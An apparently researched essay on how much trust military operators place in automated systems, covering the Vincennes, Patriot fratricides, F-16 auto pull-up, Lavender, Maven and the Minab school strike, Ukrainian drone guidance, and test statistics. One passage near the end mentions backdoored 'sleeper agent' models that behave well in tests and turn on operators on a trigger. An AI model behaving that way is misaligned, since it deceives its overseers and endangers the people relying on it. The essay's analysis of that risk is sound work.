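The ship's combat system, Aegis, combined radar, computers and missiles. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry contradicts them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what the consoles had shown, and the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares this with what the crew remembered.

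| | Ship's data | What crew members reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude before firing | Climbing past 12,000 feet | Descending, to 6,000–7,000 feet by one account |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100 |
| Route | Inside the civil air corridor | Veering off to attack |
| Type of aircraft | None determined | F-14 fighter |

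Aegis tracked the aircraft's movements and read its transponder code correctly, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The radar operators couldn't tell the aircraft's size. Civil aircraft reply in Mode III, but military aircraft can too, and Iranian ones sometimes did. The only aircraft type shown on the ship's large screens was "F-14", a label that a crew member had attached.

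The F-14 label probably arose because the identification supervisor misread a separate device that queried transponders in whatever area he selected. The device did not follow a moving aircraft by itself, and he left it set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew towards the ship. The investigators thought it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The supervisor saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and reported an F-14. One officer later jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

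The large screens couldn't show altitude as it changed, so the captain, who was watching the gunboats, depended on spoken reports. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, an operator began reporting that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that, under stress, he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Fogarty also considered the simpler explanation that the operator had confused range with altitude. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed on the wrong altitude without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the correct one. He said he had no reason to doubt the people reporting it.

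The crew trusted each other without checking Aegis's altitude reading, and they put too much faith in a code that belonged to another aircraft. "Algorithm aversion" describes this poorly, because nobody considered the altitude reading and decided it was unreliable.

Checking may not have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source, and General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe disagreed because the aircraft was heading straight for the ship from a military airfield, hadn't answered repeated warnings and was close enough to attack even from 13,000 feet. He was right that the data didn't rule out an F-14. But Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft isn't hostile, and the captain was told the aircraft was descending when it was climbing.

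The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had planned to engage. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and some of its crew took it for an airliner. The frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship. His decision was easier, since the aircraft was not flying towards him and he was not in a gun battle.

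The crew's version persisted for a while after the shooting. A report from the Vincennes that evening still described an aircraft descending through 7,800 feet. The airliner did pass that altitude, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, while falling into the sea. Crowe also said in his first public account that the aircraft was diving outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, investigators would have had little to set against Iran's account except sincere but mistaken testimony.

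Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder device follow the selected aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

### Patriot in 2003

The Army's Patriot crews made nearly the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, when they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which responded by bombing a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

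Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that one of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in air crowded with friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

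That changed with the 1991 Gulf War. Shooting down a ballistic missile takes calculations too fast for people to make, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. The Army was delighted with the results. By Hawley's account, it then used less experienced crews and gave them less training, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about reliance on the automatic mode, but it had no effect. Twelve years later, a specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything.

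The war had also exposed a serious fault in Patriot, whose tracking of incoming missiles lost precision when crews ran it continuously for long periods. *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that technical specialists already had a software patch but gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer that long without restarting it. A system can evidently keep a good overall reputation despite a fault like this, and the next crew can't learn from that reputation which conditions to avoid.

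CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* reports that Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002. It also cites criticism that training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. The crews of 2003 had learned to react quickly and trust the software.

The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed a battery to defend itself against such a missile, and the battery fired. An electronic system should have marked the Tornado as friendly, but the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that this type of identification had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises.

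In response to the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. A battery then reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

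The restraint failed because it depended on one officer remembering what another setting would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. He also doubts they ever knew for certain that they had fired at an F/A-18.

CSET adds that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track. If Hawley's account is right, this can't describe the F/A-18 incident, so CSET may be referring to the Tornado. If so, requiring human approval didn't save that aircraft either.

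Patriot did very well against the missiles it was there to stop. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles threatening defended areas, of which Patriot successfully engaged eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same skies, and Patriot wrongly attacked two aircraft. That is roughly one for every 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts. The second rate is much higher because real targets were rare, as in the lorry example.

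The board also found that air defence systems shared data badly, so a battery could be "very much alone", and that the battery's displays, software and largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. It wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that Patriot gave them too few chances to intervene, but he doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system at all. Long boredom followed by a minute of panic prepares operators badly for making a judgement, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

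Afterwards, the Army added oversight to engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, the Army still hadn't substantially lengthened the training.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, went further during the war. After the second loss, it barred batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to request permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but if one had, the restriction might have led to deaths on the ground.

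### Pilots and the automatic pull-up

The US Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s in 2014. Its software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control. The pilot can override it.

Pilots had reason to dislike this system, because they fly low on purpose and a computer that takes the controls during an attack run is a nuisance and possibly a danger. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), Lyons, Ho and colleagues examined why the test pilots had come to trust it. The designers had worked to eliminate nuisance activations by making the software wait until the last moment. The escape manoeuvre also resembled what a pilot would choose, and the pilots could see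 the system demonstrated before they had to depend on it.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues followed this up with operational F-16 pilots in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), which reports interviews from the first year of their study. Pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives and aircraft, but kept some healthy scepticism. They tended to blame faults on hardware, which may have protected the software's reputation, and they didn't think an activation would damage their own reputations. Less reassuringly, a display cue that showed an activation approaching could change how pilots flew, for example if they began to use it as a guide to how low they could go.

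In a separate comparison published the same year, Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that novice and experienced pilots trusted the system about equally, but novices said they were more prone to complacency. Like the officers' survey answers, these are statements about trust, and they don't show how often a pilot would have checked the altitude without the system.

Balis and O'Neill note that the Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set out to model pilots' trust in AI during dogfights and measure it objectively, rather than rely only on what pilots say. A pilot who trusts the AI should be able to attend to something else while it flies, and researchers can look for that in eye movements and other physical signs, as well as in how the pilot uses the controls.

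In the programme's best-known result, from 2023, AI flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and, according to the Air Force and DARPA, never had to take over during the dogfights. That is encouraging evidence about the AI's flying under test conditions, but it doesn't show how much the pilots trusted the AI, because they may have been relaxed or ready to take over at any moment. The dogfights also provide little evidence about trust in a decision to kill, because nobody fired a weapon.

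### Trust in a rescuer and trust in a weapon

| Case | Time for a person to decide | Cost if the system or crew acts wrongly | How users learn of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Under four minutes | An airliner full of people | From news of the missing flight, then data tapes |
| Patriot | Often too little to ask headquarters | Friendly aircrew killed | From the loss of an aircraft on their own side |
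| F-16 pull-up | Almost none | Usually a spoiled manoeuvre | At once, in the cockpit |
| AI dogfight tests | Seconds | A collision or a spoiled test | During the flight or from recordings |

Pilots had unusually good conditions for learning to trust the automatic pull-up. A pilot who is flying low on purpose knows immediately when an activation was unnecessary. A pilot who has lost consciousness and wakes up in a climbing aircraft has strong evidence that the system was needed, and colleagues can watch the recording. The system also guards against terrain, which can't use disguise or change tactics as an enemy can.

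An unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm, and if the system fails to act when it should, the pilot hits the ground, as would have happened without it. As long as pilots don't fly more recklessly because they have the system, a cautious person can accept it without believing it is nearly perfect. This reasoning doesn't apply to a weapon, because one that fires by mistake kills people who would otherwise have lived.

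The people endangered by too much trust in a lethal system are usually not its users. A pilot who trusts an automatic pull-up system too much risks mainly her own life, so she has every reason to notice its faults. An air defence crew may be in more danger from holding fire than from firing, while a mistaken identification harms the people in the other aircraft.

Patriot's mistakes came to light fairly easily, because an air force or airline knows when one of its aircraft is missing. A unit that attacks lorries behind enemy lines often doesn't find out when it has hit the wrong target.

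A pilot saved by an automatic pull-up may trust the next system called "automatic" somewhat more readily. Her experience is good evidence about software that avoids terrain, but very little evidence about whether other software, perhaps on the same aircraft, can tell a troop carrier from a bus.

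## AI targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Investigators could compare what the Vincennes crew remembered with the ship's data tapes. No government has released comparable records of how its forces used AI to pick targets in Gaza, Ukraine or Iran. Most of the detail comes from anonymous officers and officials, and the governments concerned dispute some of it or refuse to comment.

### Lavender and the Gospel

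The Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to recommend buildings and other structures for attack, and another called Lavender to mark people. In late 2023 the military acknowledged the Gospel on its website and described how it helped produce targets quickly. A former intelligence officer called the Gospel "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation.

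Lavender is much more contested. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli magazine +972, drew on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It looked for traits common among known militants, such as changing phones often or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

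The officers said the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified people's affiliation with Hamas about 90% of the time. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists and no longer required them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had picked someone.

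One of them told Abraham that at first they had checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but later they checked only that the target was a man, which typically took about 20 seconds. Because the militants were men, this check could catch women whom Lavender had marked wrongly, but not men. It also couldn't detect that a militant had given his phone to his brother, which the officers described as a source of error.

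The Israeli military denied in a statement that it uses an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported the military's position that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions.

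The dispute is partly about words, since a database that combines records and ranks people by them would fit the military's description fairly well and still be a decision-support system. The factual dispute is over what analysts did with the output. Even those accounts could both be true, if a written rule required an independent examination and some units spent 20 seconds on it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests more concern with speed than with accuracy.

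A December 2024 Washington Post article, *Israel built an ‘AI factory’ for war*, also relied heavily on unnamed people. It reported that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any such confirmation. The military told the newspaper that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians, and that an officer must approve every recommendation.

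The two accounts describe somewhat different procedures. Requiring one human source is a real check, though a weaker one than before, while confirming that the target is a man is hardly a check. Practice may have varied between units or over time. In both accounts, though, the army required less confirmation just as it began to use the software far more.

### What the sample check could show

If the officers' account is right, the army as an institution came to trust Lavender within two weeks, and once it approved the software, officers no longer had to look further into its results. An analyst who still had doubts could have done so, but Abraham's sources describe constant pressure for more targets.

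A random sample of several hundred people is large enough to estimate an overall error rate to within a few percentage points, provided the checkers can tell which identifications are correct. That is hard to do here. The checkers presumably judged each person from intelligence files, and if those files contained the same phone records that had caused Lavender's error, the checkers would have made the same error and counted the identification as correct.

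They were also checking affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed civil servants as well as fighters, so affiliation alone didn't make someone a lawful target. One of Abraham's sources was troubled that the data used to train Lavender had included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative". A sample check that used the same loose definition would have counted a rescue worker marked by Lavender as a correct identification.

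The sample tested only whether Lavender had identified people correctly. A second program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to his family. The sample couldn't show whether he was still there when the bomb fell, or who was with him. On the officers' account, a strike could kill a whole family and still count as a success for Lavender. According to Abraham, the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. The military denied having such a policy and said that it weighs the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

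The 90% figure was also an average for one list at one time. The officers said the threshold for marking someone changed, and a lower threshold lets in more mistakes, as with the rocket launchers. They also said a broader definition of an operative brought in police and civil defence staff. A sample from the earlier list would be weak evidence of how accurate those additions were.

The army approved Lavender knowing it had a 10% error rate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people it marked, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. That isn't a death toll, since the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked.

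In earlier wars, the army's intelligence staff assessed who had died in a strike. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this step for junior militants marked by AI, to save time. If so, the officers who used Lavender most had almost no way to find out whether it was still 90% accurate.

### Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software recognise objects in drone footage. The American company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which now covers much more of the targeting process. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the system combines over 150 kinds of data. These include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to Air Force Times, which also reports that Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike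 plans.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging items in a single program. The program can suggest targets and help rank ways of hitting them by fuel and munitions. It also takes in material from language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents.

The best-known claim for Maven is that it reduces the staff needed for targeting. Emelia Probasco of CSET reported in 2024 that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison came from the corps's own experience with the system, much of it in exercises. It measures output and doesn't show that 20 people notice as many bad targets as 2,000 did.

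Many of those 2,000 people were probably doing the tedious work of copying coordinates between programs. But someone who copies a record by hand also looks at it, and may know that the building has changed. Removing that person saves time but also removes an informal check that could catch the error.

US forces used Maven on a large scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long staff spent on each target, because they had prepared many of the targets earlier. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the school strike said that preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

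Accounts of what Claude did are less consistent. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a model that summarises documents and is far from able to make targeting decisions. The accounts may be partly compatible, since a system can suggest targets without deciding on them, but neither establishes which of the targets US forces hit came from a language model.

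### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds while classes were in session. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been part of the compound.

Counts of the dead in the Iranian school strike differ. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives the count by Drop Site News reporters, who interviewed teachers, parents and first responders. Amnesty International investigated separately. Iranian state media gave a higher figure, which news organisations have reported in two ways. Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026) gives the figure as 168 children and 14 teachers, while Gulf News'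 *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives it as 168 people in all.

| Account | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drop Site News, in WBOI | At least 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | Over 120 |
| Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media, in Aydogan | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, in Gulf News | 168 | Most |

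There is no final count. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the official figures because they came only from the Iranian authorities. Drop Site's interviews and Amnesty's work have since provided other evidence, and both put the number of children at 120 or slightly more.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. A preliminary Pentagon review found that the United States probably was, but the government still hadn't publicly accepted responsibility in September.

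The best-supported part of the explanation is that the intelligence was out of date. Satellite images show the school and the base as one compound in 2013, and a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database that supplies targets. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff loaded it into Maven.

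A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the school was the intended point of impact and that the United States had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission said US forces relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an outdated classification. The US State Department rejected the mission's findings.

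### What investigators attribute to AI

In March, Albergotti published the first detailed account of the cause, blaming human analysts rather than software. The analysts had failed to notice or record the school, according to former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The compound was a fixed target from a list built up over decades, whereas the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that software was less likely to make this error, because comparing satellite images or even searching the internet could have revealed the school.

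CNN's report in July blamed commanders. As Aydogan relates, its three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts warning that some records were years old and needed checking, and that senior officers set these aside because they wanted to move quickly. Analysts had prioritized updating records of mobile and more threatening targets over those of fixed sites like this one.

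In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed. The Los Angeles Times reported that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it's unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed.

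Palantir could be right about that, and the officials could still be right that staff relied on Maven too much. If Maven was never meant to detect old records, passing one along was not a malfunction. On this account, the staff mistakenly took the absence of a warning as evidence that someone or something had checked the record, which is a form of automation bias. Telling them that Maven was 95% accurate at recognising vehicles wouldn't have helped, because they were wrong about which tasks it performed.

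CNN's account describes a different failure, in which a commander sees an alert about old data and approves the strike anyway. That isn't too much trust in the machine, because the machine's warning was correct. Both failures could have happened with the same target if the alerts appeared in the database but not on the Maven screens that other staff were using. The published accounts don't show whether this happened.

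Some evidence suggests that people relied on Maven for a check it didn't make, and that Maven helped them prepare targets faster than before, but both claims rest on unnamed officials describing an investigation that the Pentagon hasn't published. No finding shows that AI mistook the school for a military building. Bloomberg reported that the site "emerged" as a recommended target for the first day, which doesn't show how much software contributed to the recommendation.

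Staff cuts removed another check. After a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Pentagon built up teams that map the civilians around a target and look for less harmful ways to attack it. Hegseth dismantled most of them, and Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory, and nobody knows whether one would have found the school.

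Palantir has since given Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and it has already caught some, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. Staff now have a reason to expect such warnings, which some of them wrongly expected before. Suppose 20 targets in 1,000 rest on outdated records, and careful staff would catch 12 and miss eight. If staff stop checking and rely on the new function, four will get through if it catches 16, but 12 will get through if it catches only eight. Central Command would need to know the catch rates of both the function and the staff before letting anyone check less.

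The full report could show which of these accounts is right. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but in October 2026 the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (2026). Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force its release. Officers at other commands can't use the report to learn what Maven does and doesn't check until they can read it.

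### Ukraine's drones after the link fails

Ukrainian and Russian crews use AI for a much narrower job. A pilot flies a small explosive drone by watching video from its camera, and often loses the signal just before impact. Jammers near the target can block the signal, and so can a hill or a row of houses once the drone descends.

Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack after its radio link is jammed. While the link still works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone's computer stores that part of the image. The computer then finds the closest match in each new frame and steers the drone to keep that match in the centre, without any further signal from the pilot.

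The drone can still hit something else after the pilot has picked the target. If the marked lorry passes behind another one, the software may start following the wrong lorry. Nobody can abort the strike once the link is lost, so a pilot who marks a target two seconds before losing contact has to identify it correctly in that time.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, and had cut the number needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. She relied largely on people in Ukraine's armed forces, government and industry, and their figures don't come from a controlled trial. The figures are also for equipment that is now old, since both sides change their radios and jammers every few months.

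Some crews may not have seen gains like these. By Bondar's count, only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI. The share may be small mostly because production takes time to grow. But guidance that works on a tank in an open field can lose a lorry under trees or in smoke, especially with a cheap camera, and developers are more likely to demonstrate it in an open field.

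Crews can judge whether a guidance module is worth buying by the cost per hit. If a $500 drone hits 20% of the time, each hit costs $2,500. If the module adds $100 and raises the hit rate to 60%, a hit costs $1,000. If it raises the rate only to 22%, a hit costs about $2,730, and the crew would do better to buy more plain drones. The same module could be worth buying for some parts of the front but not others.

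Pilots have a harder time learning why an attack failed when software guides the drone to its target. The video cuts out at about the moment the software takes over, so the pilot sees neither a good hit nor the point at which the tracker lost the target. A second drone watching from above can show where the first one went, but usually not whether the tracker failed, the target turned or the explosive didn't go off. A crew without that second drone may abandon the software when it works, or keep using it when it doesn't.

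Fibre-optic drones are another way to get around jamming. They unwind a thin cable as they fly, and because jammers can't block its signal, the pilot keeps control and a clear picture until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but a crew that distrusts the tracker can use these drones without relying on software to find the target again.

Ukraine's government also gives units points for strikes confirmed on video, and units can exchange the points for drones and other equipment. This gives crews a reason to record their strikes, so they should learn about successes faster than a unit that bombs buildings without checking the results. They have no similar incentive to submit video of a hit on the wrong lorry, because it earns no points.

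Crews that come to trust the tracker will want it to do more. When it loses a lorry behind a tree, the drone can crash, carry on to the last known position or search for the lorry. Searching would prevent many failed attacks. But the software may accept any similar lorry it finds, and the drone, which has no link to its pilot, will then have chosen its own target.

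## How much evidence should precede wider authority

A crew that wants its drone to search for a lost lorry will probably point to the drone's past successes. How far those successes justify the request depends on how many there were, how varied the conditions were and whether anyone checked the results. US Department of Defense policy requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but sets no figure. Statisticians can calculate one for the simplest case, a system that hasn't failed yet.

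### What a clean record can rule out

If a system has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a 50% failure rate will almost never get through 20 trials without a failure, but one with a 5% failure rate has about a 36% chance. Twenty trials without a failure are therefore strong evidence against a 50% failure rate but only weak evidence against a 5% rate.

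Statisticians usually draw the line at the failure rate that would give a clean record only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient comes to harm. For 20 trials without a failure, the limit is 13.9%. For a large number of such trials, n, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with a failure rate of 13.9% or more would complete 20 trials without a failure at most one time in 20. This doesn't mean that the system fails 13.9% of the time, or that there is a 95% chance it fails less often.

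In the Beta model, 20 successes raised an analyst's trust from 0.50 to 0.92, but her software could still have a failure rate of about one in seven. Ruling out lower failure rates takes many more trials, and even more if one fails.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

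The tester must set the number of trials beforehand. If a unit restarts the count after each error, even a system that fails 1% of the time will eventually produce 299 clean trials in a row. Restarting is legitimate after engineers change the software, but then the earlier successes no longer count either.

For very rare failures, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. According to *Certified Control* (2021), self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo, one of the leading companies, claimed 20 million miles at the time.

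### Why war weakens the calculation

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but trials in war often aren't. Suppose the lorry software labels 300 vehicles correctly during ten flights. If those are 300 independent trials, the limit is 1%. But the vehicles on each flight share the same light, dust and camera angle. If the software always gets a whole flight right or a whole flight wrong, the unit has only ten trials, and the limit is 26%. The right figure is probably between the two, and the unit can't find it by counting vehicles.

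In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) study how much correlation between trials can weaken a claim of reliability. They consider all the prior beliefs that an assessor's limited evidence allows and use the most pessimistic. In some of their scenarios, a spotless record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. A spotless record could come from a good system or from trials so alike that they amount to a single trial, while an isolated failure is evidence that the trials don't all succeed or fail together.

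An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the software's failures. A thousand correct labels are weak evidence of how the software will handle a new kind of decoy, because the enemy decides how often the decoy appears. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but turn against their operators when a particular trigger appears. They base this warning on laboratory findings, not on a known case in a targeting system. If the tests don't include the trigger, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the tampering.

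A system needs separate evidence for each place and season in which it will be used. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston wouldn't necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The 3/n rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If 240 of the 300 clean trials were in the desert and 60 were in towns, the limit is about 1.2% for the desert and 4.9% for towns. If only 20 of the town trials were at night, the limit for towns at night is 13.9%.

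A strike can't count as a success until someone knows what the target was. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a report that they found none. If a unit would discover only one wrong strike in ten, then after 299 strikes with no known error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, ten times the limit that would apply if the unit discovered every wrong strike. If it would discover none of them, the record sets no upper limit on the error rate.

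The type of failure matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine records for a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. If the records count failures without separating needless interventions from missed dangers, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. A targeting log that records only "four errors in 1,000" has the same defect, because it doesn't separate the types of error.

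Interventions also make it harder to learn what would have happened without them. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct the alternative from data recorded beforehand. Similarly, a unit that refuses or aborts a strike should keep the footage and find out later what the targeted vehicle was.

Finally, a software update can make the count obsolete. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that developers of the Delta battlefield system in Ukraine sent out updates within days rather than months. A unit that verifies 40 cases a week and gets a new version every month will never reach 299 on any version. Evidence from earlier versions can carry over if there is good reason to believe the new version is no worse, and Salako and Muhammad cite statistical work on how to use that evidence. Running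 both versions on the same known cases could provide that reason.

### What 90% correct can hide

Israeli officers said that a check of several hundred names marked by Lavender found about 90% were correct. Because the check found errors, the zero-failure formula doesn't apply, but the sample still gives a range for the accuracy of the whole list. If 270 of 300 names were correct, that accuracy was probably between 86% and 93%, assuming the sample was random and the checkers made no mistakes.

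Even a precise average can hide large differences between groups. The groups in this table are invented, but together they give the same 90%.

| Why the software marked the person | Names checked | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Several unrelated sources | 200 | 4 | 98% |
| Mostly phone records | 70 | 14 | 80% |
| Contact with one known militant | 30 | 12 | 60% |
| All names | 300 | 30 | 90% |

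A commander who sees only the bottom row might approve the whole list. One who sees the other rows would at least refuse to rely on a single contact, which produced 10% of the names and 40% of the errors. The 60% for that group is uncertain because it is based on 30 people, and the true share of errors in the group could be from about 25% to 58%. The remedy is to check more names from this group than a random sample would include.

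Overall accuracy also depends on how much of the list each group supplies. If the army later needed more names and each group supplied a third of the list, overall accuracy would fall from 90% to about 79%, even though the software would be no less accurate for any group.

### Authority in stages

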